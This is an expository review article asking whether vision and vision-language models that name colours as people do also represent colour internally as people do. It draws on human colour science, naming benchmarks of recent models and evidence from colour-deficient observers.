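# Do vision models that name colours as people do also represent colour as people do?

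## What is a colour category, and where could a vision model hold one?

A colour category is a set of colours that people treat as one kind, such as all the shades an English speaker would call green. Most categories have a best example, such as the greenest green, and boundaries where one name gives way to another. Vision models are computer programs that learn from large collections of pictures to recognise or describe what an image contains. Many of them name a patch of colour roughly as a person would. They may still not represent colour as people do in the numbers they compute between picture and answer, because different internal arrangements can lead to the same name. Researchers who study whether they do have borrowed their materials and many of their arguments from the older study of colour in people.

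### From light to a colour word

The human retina has three types of cone, the light-sensitive cells that serve colour vision. L, M and S cones respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths respectively. The cones turn any mixture of wavelengths into three signals, which is why three numbers are enough to specify a colour. Cells further along, in the retina and then in the thalamus (a relay station in the brain), compare the signals from different cones. *Misconceptions about colour categories* describes three channels at this second stage. One adds L and M to give brightness, another takes the difference between L and M, and the third takes the difference between S and the sum of L and M. The two difference channels carry the opponent signals. Researchers still debate what the cortex does with these signals.

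Colour as described so far varies smoothly in hue, lightness and saturation (how vivid a colour is), with no division into kinds. Estimates of how many colours people can tell apart range from a thousand to two million, depending on the conditions (Aizenman, Goll and colleagues, 2026, *Swiping colors in virtual reality*). English mostly uses eleven words for them. On the whole, the categories these words name don't follow from the opponent signals. The boundary between green and blue sits at one pole of the L-against-M axis, but one pole of the S axis falls at the most typical purple, in the middle of a category. At least part of the grouping must therefore happen after the retina.

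### Measuring how far apart two colours are

A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers, usually from 0 to 255, for how strongly a screen should drive its red, green and blue lights. A vision model receives these RGB values. Equal distances between RGB values do not look like equal differences in colour. Full green (0, 255, 0) and full blue (0, 0, 255) are both exactly 255 units from black, but on a scale of perceived lightness from 0 for black to 100 for white, the green is about 88 and the blue about 32. The eye is far more sensitive to the green light than to the blue, and RGB distances do not reflect this.

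The lightness scale in that example belongs to CIELAB, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination defined in 1976. It describes a colour by its lightness (L), its position between green and red (a) and its position between blue and yellow (b). The aim was that equal distances should look about equally large, distance being the ordinary straight-line kind:

ΔE = √[(ΔL)² + (Δa)² + (Δb)²]

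CIEDE2000 is a later formula that works from the same coordinates and corrects some of CIELAB's unevenness. It splits the difference into lightness, chroma (C, roughly saturation) and hue (H), and divides each by a weight:

ΔE₀₀ = √[(ΔL/wL)² + (ΔC/wC)² + (ΔH/wH)² + r·(ΔC/wC)·(ΔH/wH)]

The chroma weight wC grows with chroma, so a step between two vivid colours counts for less than the same step between two greyish ones. The last term, with its factor r, lets chroma and hue differences interact, which mainly corrects the distances between blues. The choice of measure can change which of two pairs of colours is further apart. Burambekova and Shamoi (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Color Models for Human Perception and Visual Color Difference*, computed several distances for the same ten pairs of colours. One pair was 191 apart in RGB and 29 in CIEDE2000, while another was 145 apart in RGB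 and 52 in CIEDE2000.

None of these spaces exactly maps what people see. *Misconceptions about colour categories* calls them "only coarsely approximate", and there may be no single correct map. Li and Nagai (2024), in *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects*, measured sensitivity to barely visible differences and to two sizes of larger ones at 32 hues. The pattern around the hue circle changed with the size of the difference, and over a wide range of hues it roughly reversed. A formula that fits small differences well may therefore fit large ones badly.

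### Chips, languages and basic colour terms

To compare colour words across languages, researchers usually show speakers the same set of Munsell chips, standard colour samples from a system that orders colours by hue, lightness and chroma. Of the 330 chips, 320 are coloured (40 hues at eight levels of lightness) and ten are greys from black to white. *Delving Deeper Into Color Space* points out that each coloured chip has the highest chroma available for its hue and lightness, so duller colours go almost untested.

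Brent Berlin and Paul Kay used nearly the same set of chips in 1969 with speakers of 20 languages. They first asked for each language's basic colour terms, which are roughly single words that speakers use consistently, that apply to any sort of object, and that do not fall under another colour word. "Dark blue" fails because it is two words, "blond" because it applies to hair, and "crimson" because crimson is a red. Speakers then marked all the chips each term covered and chose its best example, the focal colour. Berlin and Kay concluded that all languages draw on the same eleven categories and acquire words for them in a partly fixed order. Critics objected that the sample was small, that some languages had a single speaker, and that every speaker knew English and lived near San Francisco.

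The World Color Survey was a response to those objections. Beginning in the late 1970s, fieldworkers, most of them linguist-missionaries, collected colour names from an average of 24 speakers in each of 110 unwritten languages, showing them 330 chips one at a time in a fixed scrambled order. Kay and Cook summarise the results in *World Color Survey*. One analysis tested whether the centres of colour categories from all the languages cluster more than chance would predict. It rotated each language's naming pattern around the hue circle by a random angle, repeated this 1,000 times, and never produced centres as tightly clustered as the real ones. Focal colours cluster even more tightly. A few languages break the pattern, and speakers of the same language differ more about the best red or green than the averages for different languages do.

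That is good evidence that colour naming is far from arbitrary. (Kay is the Kay of Berlin and Kay.) It is less clear what it shows about vision, partly because of the chips. The most vivid chip is more vivid for some hues than for others, and the focal colours lie close to the hues where vividness peaks. Witzel and Gegenfurtner (2018), in *Color Perception*, regard those peaks as a peculiarity of the stimulus set, with no counterpart in human colour perception. If they are right, people may agree on best examples partly because the same chips stand out to them. The worry also applies to models, which researchers now test with the same 330 chips, as in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025).

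### Vision or language?

One side of an old dispute holds that colour categories come from the visual system and that languages merely label them. The clustering in the World Color Survey supports this, as do experiments in which babies too young to talk react more to a change of hue that crosses an adult category boundary than to one within a category. The other side holds that people learn categories from the speakers around them, and cites the variation between languages. By one count, Himba, a Namibian language, has five basic colour categories, English has eleven, Russian twelve and Korean fifteen.

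The infant evidence does not settle the question, because all the babies were at least several months old and had grown up among people who use colour words. *The origin of color categories* (Garside, Chang and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested macaques, which have nearly the same colour vision as people but no language. Four animals saw a coloured disc and, after a short delay, had to pick the identical colour from four options. Over 209,456 trials, their mistakes tended towards two regions, a peach and a teal, as one would expect if the animals had two categories there.

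Another possible explanation is that the colour space was uneven. The experimenters had spaced their 64 colours evenly in CIELUV, a colour space related to CIELAB, and if CIELUV is uneven, some neighbouring colours are harder to tell apart than others. A category would make an animal mistake a colour at its edge for the one at its centre more often than the reverse, whereas uneven spacing would make both mistakes equally common. The macaques' errors fitted uneven spacing, although one monkey did have a category of its own, at pea green, which shows that the method can find one. When the same analysis was applied to data from people, both explanations were needed.

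Garside and colleagues infer that a population needs something like language to share colour categories. Their results from four monkeys are better evidence that vision like ours is not enough than that something like language is necessary, because monkeys differ from people in more than speech. Perhaps the more useful lesson here is that an uneven measure of colour distance can produce what looks like a category, and could do so in a model as easily as in a monkey.

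Many researchers now take a middle position. As *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* (2026) describes it, populations widely share the best examples of each colour category, while the boundaries vary with language and culture.

### Categorical perception depends on the task

Psychologists use the term categorical perception when people's colour categories change how they see colours, not just how they sort them. The claim is that two colours on opposite sides of a category boundary look more different, or are easier to tell apart, than two equally spaced colours on the same side. The evidence for this is mixed, although many textbooks present it as established, and much of the inconsistency comes from the tasks that experimenters gave people.

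The most basic measure is the discrimination threshold, the smallest difference a person can detect. If categories shaped early vision, thresholds should dip at the category boundaries. Witzel and Gegenfurtner report that thresholds follow the opponent signals instead. The green-blue boundary is an exception because it coincides with an opponent axis, where sensitivity is high anyway. This misled people for years, as a large share of the early experiments tested only that boundary.

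Category effects do appear when colour differences are larger and people must respond quickly. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers respond faster to pairs that straddle the two, while English speakers do not. Effects like this disappear when people are occupied with a verbal task or have had extensive practice. Wakui, Mylonas and colleagues (2025), in *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search*, had British and Himba participants look for one odd hue among twelve others and found an effect at the boundaries of each group's own language. Li and Nagai found sensitivity peaks at four of six category boundaries, mostly for large differences. The evidence that the size of the difference matters is suggestive at best, because the direct comparison of large with small differences was significant at only two of 31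 hues.

A reasonable reading is that colour categories influence attention and quick judgement but not the finest discriminations. If so, there is no single answer to how people represent colour. A comparison between a person and a model has to state which human measurement it uses, because the result may depend on that choice.

### Where a model could keep a category

The encoder is the part of a vision model that turns an image into numbers, using a series of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes them through a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights over millions of images until the final output suits the task. An embedding is the list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that an encoder produces for one image at a specified layer.

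To study how a vision model represents colour, a researcher can fill an image with the colour of one Munsell chip, run it through the encoder and record the embedding. Doing this for all 330 chips gives 330 points in a space of several hundred dimensions, and the researcher can then compare the distances between those points with the distances people perceive between the chips. An early layer may keep something close to the raw RGB values, while a late one may have merged shades that made no difference to the training task. Whether a model has a category of green may therefore depend on which layer the researcher examines.

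Models also differ in where a colour word comes into the picture, if it does at all.

A *vision-only encoder* learns from images without text. It may be trained to sort photographs into object classes, or to recognise that two croppings come from the same photograph. Such a model has no colour words. Some classes in the widely used ImageNet collection have names like "red fox" or "black swan", but the network is trained on class numbers, not the names. To get a colour name from the encoder, a researcher has to add something, typically a simple classifier trained on the embeddings with labels that people supplied. The names come from those labels, but how easily the classifier learns them depends on how the encoder arranges colours. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* examines a network of this kind, which makes it a useful test of whether categories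 can form without colour words.

An *image-text matcher* has two encoders, one for images and one for text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known example. Training moves the embedding of a picture towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To get a colour name, a researcher embeds a patch of colour and a phrase such as "the colour green" for each candidate word, then takes the word whose phrase is nearest to the patch. The name comes from that comparison, so it depends on the list of words and on how the researcher phrases them. Because captions contain colour words, training also brings human colour naming into the image encoder.

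A *vision-language model that answers in words* attaches an image encoder to a language model. A connector converts the image embeddings into a form the language model can use, and the language model then produces the colour name as the most probable next word. A correct name doesn't show which component did the categorising. The line between green and blue could already be present in the encoder, the connector could introduce it, or the language model could impose it on colour information that varies smoothly. Most of these language models have also been trained on vast amounts of text, which contains plenty about colour, for instance that orange lies between red and yellow.

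### Four things "the same category" could mean

Suppose a model and a group of English speakers both have a category corresponding to "blue". Their categories could be the same in at least four ways, each of which needs its own test.

A model matches people in naming if, for example, it gives the word "blue" to the chips that people call blue. This kind of match is the easiest to check and the least demanding.

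A model has the same **boundaries** as people if, for example, its blue ends at the same hue as theirs. High agreement on names is weak evidence of this. If a model named all 330 chips as people do, except that its green-blue boundary lay one hue step over at every level of lightness, at most eight chips would change name, and the model would still agree with people on at least 322, or 98 per cent. Human boundaries also shift. Aizenman and colleagues had people in a virtual-reality game strike coloured cubes with whichever of two coloured sabers matched better, and when the range of hues on offer moved, the border between blue and green moved part of the way with it. A small mismatch between model and person may therefore be no larger than the mismatch between two experiments on people.

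**Same graded membership.** People judge some blues to be better examples of blue than others. In the data that Witzel and Gegenfurtner present, observers name chips near the middle of a category with over 90 per cent consistency, and consistency drops towards the edges. A model could put its boundary in the right place and still treat every chip inside it alike, or rank the chips differently from people. The model's top answer alone doesn't show how it grades the chips, so a test needs the probabilities it gives to each name, or the distances of the chips from the focal colour in the embedding space.

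In people, a colour category supplies a word and also speeds certain judgements. The equivalent in a model would be later computation that depends on the distinction between blue and green, so that altering the distinction inside the model changes the output. A classifier trained on the model's embeddings can separate blue from green even if nothing in the model relies on that distinction. A model might also rely heavily on a division among colours that English has no word for, and a test built from English colour names would miss it.

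## How closely do models name colours as people do?

Vision-language models that answer in words mostly name the clearest examples of each colour as English speakers do. They match English speakers much less closely on other colours. It is hard to say how much of this difference comes from model error, because people also disagree about those colours, and few researchers have collected human names for the same pictures they showed the models.

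### One word for each of 330 chips

Gomez-Villa and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*. They gave Berlin and Kay's naming task to six openly available models, each with seven to nine billion parameters. Each model saw the 330 Munsell chips and was told to answer as a participant in a colour naming survey, using the single most basic and common word that fitted. Compounds such as "blue-green" and modifiers such as "light" or "yellowish" were not allowed. These instructions push a model towards the basic colour terms, so the test mostly measures where the model applies those terms and gives little evidence of which words it would choose without them.

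The researchers scored the answers against three references. One is a set of names that Sturges and Whitfield collected from people in 1995 for 111 vivid, typical chips on which people agree strongly. The other two, NICE and Benavente, cover all 330 chips but are computational models fitted to human naming data, so an answer counts as wrong if it differs from their predictions of what people would say.

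| Model | 111 chips, human names | 330 chips, NICE | 330 chips, Benavente |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4.1V 9B | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Molmo 7B | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| JanusPro 7B | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In their text, Gomez-Villa and colleagues give ranges of 94 to 98 per cent on the 111 chips and 70 to 83 per cent on all 330, narrower than the table's 83 to 100 per cent and about 64 to 83 per cent. The text also mentions five models where the table has six, but leaving out any one model would not reconcile the ranges, so the table's are safer to use.

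The scores on all 330 chips include the 111 easy ones, so they overstate agreement on the rest. If each model agrees with NICE on the easy chips as often as it agrees with people, Molmo's 82 per cent overall implies about 73 per cent on the other 219 chips, and MiniCPM's 64 per cent implies about 52 per cent. This rough arithmetic suggests that the best of these models differ from NICE on about a quarter of the less typical colours, and the worst on nearly half.

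Some of that gap would remain even if the models named colours as people do, because people don't fully agree with each other. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) compares names that English speakers gave online with names that other English speakers gave in a laboratory. The agreement score was only 0.73 to 0.75, depending on whether the online group chose from a list or answered freely. That score is on a different scale from the percentages above, so it can't serve as a ceiling for them, but it does mean that 100 per cent is the wrong target for the full set of chips.

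### What models call a colour when they can say anything

In a second experiment, Gomez-Villa and colleagues relaxed the one-word rule. They took 957 colours from a thesaurus that other researchers had built from a large online naming survey, and showed the models each colour as a plain square image. They asked for a simple name or description in everyday language. Because the models choose their words partly at random, each model named each colour 100 times.

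All the models used a core of 21 terms, which made up 67.7 per cent of the answers. These are the eleven basic English terms plus peach, magenta, lavender, teal, turquoise, olive, maroon, tan, coral and beige. Gomez-Villa and colleagues contrast the 21 terms with the eleven categories of the human studies, but I doubt the contrast means much.

The eleven basic terms are those that pass Berlin and Kay's tests, but English speakers who answer freely also use words like "teal" and "beige". The figure of 21 also depends on the choice of models, since one model with a small vocabulary would shrink the shared list.

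Beyond the core, the models differ considerably. More than 88 per cent of the answers from GLM4.1V and MiniCPM were among the 21 terms, compared with roughly half for Qwen2.5 and JanusPro. The extra terms are mostly basic terms with modifiers. Given a strip of different blues, GLM4.1V called them all "blue", while Qwen2.5 divided them into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue". The wording also changes with the language of the prompt and the size of the attached language model.

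Gomez-Villa and colleagues also looked for focal colours. They counted a colour as focal if the model gave it the same name in a large enough share of its 100 answers, whereas Berlin and Kay asked for a best example. With the threshold at half the answers, GLM4.1V had focal colours for 30 names, and with the threshold at all 100 it had them for 24. MiniCPM fell from 24 names to 20, JanusPro from 37 to 2 and Qwen2.5 from 14 to 2.

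How consistently a model names a colour is different from how good an example the colour is, so those drops may mean less than they appear to. A model that wavers between "blue" and "light blue" loses a focal colour without being confused about what it sees. Each model also ran at its default temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, which may explain some of the differences.

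To find out what drives the names, they described each colour by its hue, saturation and value (brightness), sorted each of these into bins, and calculated its mutual information with the names:

I(X; N) = Σ p(x, n) · log[ p(x, n) / (p(x) · p(n)) ]

Here p(x, n) is how often bin x and name n occur together, and p(x) and p(n) are how often each occurs overall. The result is zero when, for example, knowing the hue doesn't help predict the name. The weight of hue is its result divided by the total for all three.

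For the 21 shared terms, hue had the largest weight in every model, from 58 per cent in Qwen2.5 to 74 per cent in Molmo. Brightness had a weight of 31 per cent in Qwen2.5 and 14 to 16 per cent in the others. For names with modifiers, hue's weight fell to just over 50 per cent. For MiniCPM's rarer names, hue and saturation each had a weight of 36 per cent.

Part of hue's lead may come from the method, because the researchers used 20 bins for hue and ten for each of the others, and finer bins tend to raise mutual information. Every model had the same bins, though, so the differences between models are more trustworthy. They suggest that models with similar core vocabularies can weigh hue and brightness differently when naming colours. There are no comparable weights for people, so it is unclear which model is closest to them in this respect.

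In all the models, "green" covered the widest range of hues, while "yellow" and "orange" covered narrow ones. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) notes that human colour categories also differ in size. However, Gomez-Villa and colleagues measured the ranges in degrees of hue in HSV, a simple rearrangement of RGB. In both, equal steps do not look equally different to people, so the widths are hard to compare with human ones.

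### Colours on objects and in photographs

The colours people name are rarely on plain squares, so Gomez-Villa and colleagues rendered three-dimensional objects, including cubes, spheres, mugs, sofas and teddy bears, in all 957 colours and under several kinds of lighting. The models often gave the same colour different names on different objects. Qwen2.5 used the 21 shared terms in 55 per cent of its answers about plain squares and 90 per cent of those about objects. InternVL3 added a modifier in about 54 per cent of its answers about sofas and 6.4 per cent of those about cubes.

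Most of this is a change in how finely the model describes a colour. Calling a cube "blue" and a sofa of the same colour "light blue" doesn't change which colours count as blue. A rendered object also has highlights and shadows, so its pixels are not all one colour. People's colour judgements also depend on the object, and nobody asked people to name the colours in these renderings. The experiment does show that a model's names for colour chips don't reliably predict its names for the colours of objects.

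Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested people alongside 32 vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 in *ColorBench*, a benchmark of eleven colour tasks. In the task closest to naming, they chose from a set of answers to say what colour an object in a picture was, or whether a given colour was present. People got 92.0 per cent right. The best model, Google's Gemini 2 Flash, got 82.9 per cent when told to reason step by step, and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 77.6 per cent with the same instruction. On the reverse task, finding the object of a named colour, the best models nearly matched people, at 89.6 per cent against 90.1.

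The gap was wider where colour was only part of the problem. People counted the colours in an image correctly 62.0 per cent of the time, compared with 43.1 per cent for the best model, but the task tests counting as much as colour. Liang and colleagues also converted the pictures to greyscale to check whether the models were using colour, and accuracy fell on most tasks.

Accuracy on colour illusions is also an odd measure of likeness to people. Illusions make people see something other than what is in the pixels, so a model that saw exactly as people do would make the same mistakes. On the benchmark's colour illusions, people scored 63.0 per cent and the best model 50.5, but these scores don't show whether the same illusions fool both.

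Written words can also interfere with colour naming. According to heise online's *Stroop effect*, a US team showed GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 and two older models colour words printed in the wrong colour. The models named the printed colour correctly when there were only a few words, but their errors rose sharply as the number of words increased. People slow down on this test but can do it.

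### Reading the plates for colour-vision deficiency

Ishihara plates are discs of coloured dots, some of which form a number. People who lack working L cones (protanopia) or M cones (deuteranopia) confuse reds with greens, and often see a different number or none. On one plate, most people read 8, while people with either condition read 3.

Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods*, showed 25 of these plates to six models. After confirming that the models could explain the test and the conditions, they told each model what kind of colour vision it had and asked what number it saw. When told it had normal vision, GPT-4o gave the right number 90.5 per cent of the time and a smaller model, mPLUG-Owl3, did so 71.4 per cent of the time. The other four scored between 0 and 52 per cent. No model scored above 24 per cent when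 told it had protanopia or deuteranopia. Adding descriptions of the condition and worked examples made little difference.

Hayashi and colleagues conclude that the models fall back on normal colour vision. Their table of individual answers supports this for mPLUG-Owl3, which gave nearly the same numbers whatever colour vision it was supposed to have. Its one correct answer under protanopia was for the plate that everybody reads as 12. GPT-4o, by contrast, changed its answer on 16 of the 25 plates when told that it was protanopic, but was right on only 4 of the 17 plates that have a correct number. It seems to have had the information that its answers should change, but no way to work out the new ones.

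This is weak evidence about whether the models' own colour vision resembles ours. A person with normal vision would probably also do badly if asked to answer as someone with protanopia. The high score for normal vision is also less impressive than it looks, because the plates are more than a century old and their answers are easy to find. On the newly generated plates in ColorBench, GPT-4o scored 58.6 per cent, or 66.8 with step-by-step reasoning, against 94.0 for people. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but GPT-4o may have memorised some of the answers to the original plates.

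### Models released in 2026

The models above are mostly small or old. Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the flagship models of April 2026, along with five open models. For the naming task, they rendered eight patches from the ColorChecker, a standard chart for calibrating cameras, as they would look under each of five lights, from a warm 2,700 kelvin to a cool 9,000. They asked the models to name each patch's colour using one of the eleven basic terms.

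Under the neutral daylight setting, the best of eight models from several companies matched the reference name on only three of the eight patches, and nearly every model got yellow, purple and brown wrong. But each reference name is that of the nearest entry, by straight-line distance in CIELAB, in a standard list of colour names, not a name that people gave the patch. When nearly all the models miss a colour as easy as yellow, a fault in the reference is at least as plausible as a fault in the models. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures and single prompt may have limited the scores.

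They also report that, as the light changed, the models kept the same name for a patch 68 to 85 per cent of the time. A model can score well on this by repeating a wrong name, and one small model answered "brown" for nearly every warm-looking patch. On the few patches that a model had named correctly in daylight, seven of the eight models tied at 73 per cent, and the flagship models had no advantage. It isn't clear that people would do better, since someone who sees a single patch has little evidence about the colour of the light.

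In *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, Frontera Del Valle (2026) let five models name colours freely around a circle of hues in CIELAB. He showed each hue three times, at different sizes and positions, and kept it only if the model used the same word every time. Each model had a different set of stable names. Only one had a "red", only one had a "teal", and one had just four names. The circle keeps lightness fixed, which partly explains the missing reds. Its swatch for red is a pale (238, 146, 146) in RGB, which Qwen3-VL-4B reasonably called pink.

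This matters for any test that offers a fixed list of colour words, as ColorBench and the benchmark by Yue and colleagues do. If the list omits the word a model would otherwise use for a swatch, the model's score depends on which listed word it picks instead.

### Clear examples and boundaries

Frontera Del Valle's experiment also examines boundaries without relying on human names. After finding each model's stable names, he showed Qwen3-VL-4B four coloured squares and asked which colour had been at a given position, offering names from the model's own vocabulary. The model was right about 99 per cent of the time for the hues he had used to choose the names, but 84 per cent of the time for hues 10 to 20 degrees from the middle of a named range. So it is less reliable away from its clear examples even when judged by its own names, though the task also requires it to keep track of positions.

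An older result shows how a model can agree with people on the clear cases of a colour name but draw its boundary elsewhere. When researchers gave GPT-4 the 330 Munsell colours as text codes, with no image, and a list of 15 names, its most common answer was "turquoise" for 46 of them. People chose it most often for only 15. GPT-4's use of the word evidently overlapped with people's, but it also covered many colours that people would call something else. Agreement varies widely across newer language models, and larger ones tuned to follow instructions do better, according to *Evolution and compression in LLMs*.

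Models name colours as people do only for clear examples, so the question of whether they share an internal colour space starts from a real match only for those examples. People name colours near the boundaries less consistently, so a fair test there would compare how people's answers divide between, say, "blue" and "green" with how a model's answers divide. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), which covers 162 CLIP-type models, reports such a comparison, in which the spread of the models' choices differed from the spread of people's.

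## Can the same colour names come from different internal arrangements?

A vision model could name every colour as English speakers do, including the colours near the boundaries, and still have a different internal colour space, because naming discards most of the detail about a colour. With eleven basic terms for 330 colour chips, each term covers thirty chips on average. A name shows only which side of each boundary a colour falls on. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one account of what produced it.

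### Four chips and three models

Suppose everyone calls colour chips 1 and 2 green and chips 3 and 4 blue. Three imaginary models each place the chips along a single internal line, and label positions below 1.5 "green" and positions above it "blue".

| | Chip 1 (green) | Chip 2 (green) | Chip 3 (blue) | Chip 4 (blue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model B | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3 |
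| Model C | 0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 3 |

All three models give the same names. Model A spaces the chips evenly, so nothing about the line suggests a category, and 1.5 is just the point where the name changes. In model C, the two greens almost coincide, as do the two blues, and a wide gap separates the pairs. This is roughly what people mean when they say that a system represents colour categorically. Model B has the opposite arrangement. Its closest pair is chips 2 and 3, the only neighbours with different names. Those two chips are thirteen times further apart in C than in B.

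The names don't even determine the order of the chips. A model that placed chip 2 at 0 and chip 1 at 1.4 would still call both green.

Measuring the distances would reveal the difference between B and C, provided the researcher compares them with a measure that is sensitive to it. Four chips make six pairs, so each model has six distances. Ranking each model's distances from smallest to largest and correlating the two rankings gives 0.82, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation is high, even though the models differ on the most interesting pair, because the chips lie in the same order in both. The two end chips are therefore the furthest apart in both models, the pairs two steps apart come next, and only the three neighbouring pairs can change places in the ranking. Correlating the distances themselves gives 0.21.

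### The general case

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves far more room for this than a line does. Write φ(x) for the embedding of a colour x. A simple way to get a name from it is to compute a score for each word k:

s(k, x) = w(k) · φ(x) + b(k)

Here w(k) is a list of weights for that word and b(k) is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The word with the highest score is the model's answer. Most image classifiers end with this step, as does the simple classifier that researchers add to an encoder to get colour names from it.

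Now multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix A, that is, a matrix whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Such a matrix can stretch, squash, shear or rotate the whole space. To compensate, replace each w(k) by (A⁻¹)ᵀw(k), where ᵀ means swapping the matrix's rows and columns. The new score is

(A⁻¹)ᵀw(k) · Aφ(x) + b(k) = w(k) · A⁻¹Aφ(x) + b(k) = w(k) · φ(x) + b(k)

which is the old score. Every name stays the same, and so does every probability that the model computes from the scores. This holds for any colour that anyone could show the model, in any picture, and not only for the chips in a test.

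The similarities between colours do change. Researchers often measure them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a green chip has the embedding (2, 1) and a blue chip has the embedding (1, 2). If the weights are (1, 0) for "green" and (0, 1) for "blue", and the constants are zero, the green chip scores 2 for "green" and 1 for "blue", and the blue chip scores 1 for "green" and 2 for "blue". The cosine similarity of the two embeddings is 0.80.

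If we stretch the first dimension tenfold and divide the first weight by ten, the chips move to (20, 1) and (10, 2). The scores stay the same, but the cosine similarity is now 0.99. Another matrix moves the chips to (1, 0) and (0, 1), with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2), which leaves the scores unchanged but gives a cosine similarity of 0. So the same two names and scores are compatible with chips whose vectors point in almost the same direction and with chips whose vectors are perpendicular.

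The only matrices A that preserve all cosine similarities are those that rotate the space, possibly with a reflection, and scale it equally in every direction. This means AᵀA must be a multiple of the identity matrix.

If an embedding has 768 numbers and no chip's embedding is a weighted sum of the other chips' embeddings, then for any other set of 330 points that meets the same condition, there is an invertible matrix that maps the chips to those points. The names of all 330 chips, even with the exact scores, then place essentially no limit on how similar the chips are to one another. In practice, patches of plain colour probably differ along only a few directions, so the matrix would have to stretch other directions enormously to reach an arbitrary arrangement.

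The main weakness of the argument is that it shows different arrangements can produce the same colour names, but not how likely this is. Training doesn't choose a matrix at random, and two models that learn from similar photographs may well end up with similar arrangements. Some designs also rule out many of the matrices. CLIP scores a picture against a phrase by the cosine between their embeddings, so the compensating stretch in the formula above would usually change the scores. But CLIP's training compares pictures only with captions, never with each other, so the distances between colour patches are still a by-product of matching pictures to captions.

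### The same words from different eyes

Something similar happens in people who lack L or M cones (protanopes and deuteranopes). They use "red" and "green" in everyday life much as other people do, even though, on the standard account, their two remaining cone types leave them with only yellow and blue hues, besides white, grey and black.

In 1978 Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich asked three protanopes to arrange 15 small coloured caps by similarity, starting from a blue one. Two of the three put the caps in the muddled order typical of protanopes, then named them as accurately as someone with normal vision (Broackes 2009, *What do the colour-blind see?*). As Uchikawa (2014) notes in *Categorical Color Perception of Color Normal and Deficient Observers*, they used dissimilar names for colours that looked similar to them. Model B has the same arrangement, since its closest pair has two different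 names.

How they do it is less clear. Jameson and Hurvich suggested a rule that links names to lightness, such as "if dark, then red". Broackes objects that this rule would not work very well, since many greens are darker than many reds. Both protanopes correctly named the one cap in the test that broke the rule.

Uchikawa tested a larger range of colours and changed the light. Two people with normal vision, three protanopes and two deuteranopes each named 424 colour samples twice, using the eleven basic terms. He then found the centre, in a colour space, of the samples each person had given each name. Under white light, the centres for both deuteranopes and one protanope resembled those of a person with normal vision, although the deuteranopes' centres covered a smaller range. The other two protanopes used all eleven names, but their centres were close together along the red-green direction.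 When Uchikawa plotted their answers against the signals from the two cone types they have, the names separated clearly, mostly by lightness and partly by saturation.

The deuteranopes also differed from the person with normal vision under strongly red or blue light. Their centres collapsed along the red-green direction, whereas that person's hardly moved. Uchikawa attributes this to the loss of the cues they normally rely on. He also describes an earlier experiment he ran with two colleagues. People with two cone types named real colour chips much as others do, but did worse when the colours appeared on a monitor, and worse again when the patches were small and brief. When the colours all had the same luminance, they confused names along the red-green direction.

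This is good evidence that similar names can come from different processing, though the sample was only seven people. The remaining protanope named colours almost normally under every light, so changing the conditions does not always reveal a difference.

Later studies with more participants found the same mixture of competence and error. *Variability and systematic differences in normal, protan, and deutan color naming* (Nagy, Németh and colleagues, 2014) found that a relatively large group of people with red-green deficiencies named nearly single-wavelength lights better than expected, but far less consistently than people with normal vision. Many such people also know where they will make naming errors. In *"Red-Green" or "Brown-Green" Dichromats?* (Moreira, Lillo and Álvaro, 2021), 17 protanopes and deuteranopes pointed to all the colours in a set of 102 that each basic term could describe,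 and 31 estimated in words how hard they found the terms to tell apart. The two sets of results agreed closely.

The internal arrangement can differ even within a single eye. Some women who carry a gene for colour deficiency have patches of retina that lack one cone type, next to patches that have all three. Wachtler and colleagues (2004) cite a 1976 study in which such women consistently used "red", "green", "yellow" and "blue" for lights that fell on either kind of patch. Wachtler and colleagues conclude that a person can have more colour categories than the number of cone types would suggest.

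The argument needs colour-deficient people to have a different arrangement of colours, but theirs may differ less than the cap test suggests. Broackes reviews evidence that most people with two cone types confuse red, green and yellow lights in a patch about one degree wide but can tell them apart in a patch of ten degrees or more. If so, some of the agreement in naming comes from having similar information. The arrangements still seem to differ, since Shepard and Cooper found in 1992 that these people arranged colour words in the usual circle but not the colours themselves (Sayim and Jameson, 2005, *Semantic and Perceptual Representations of Color*).

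### Categories that outlast their names

In the opposite case, a person names colours wrongly but still groups them mostly as before. Siuda-Krzywicka, Witzel and colleagues (2019), in *Color Categorization Independent of Color Naming*, studied RDS, a man who had a stroke at the back of the left side of his brain. He passed the Ishihara plates and reported no change in how colours looked, but he struggled to name them. Shown 26 coloured patches three times each, he named 34 per cent correctly, against 93 per cent for people of similar age and background. He named black, white and grey correctly 83 per cent of the time. He often found a name by thinking of an object, reasoning that a patch was the colour of blood and so must be red.

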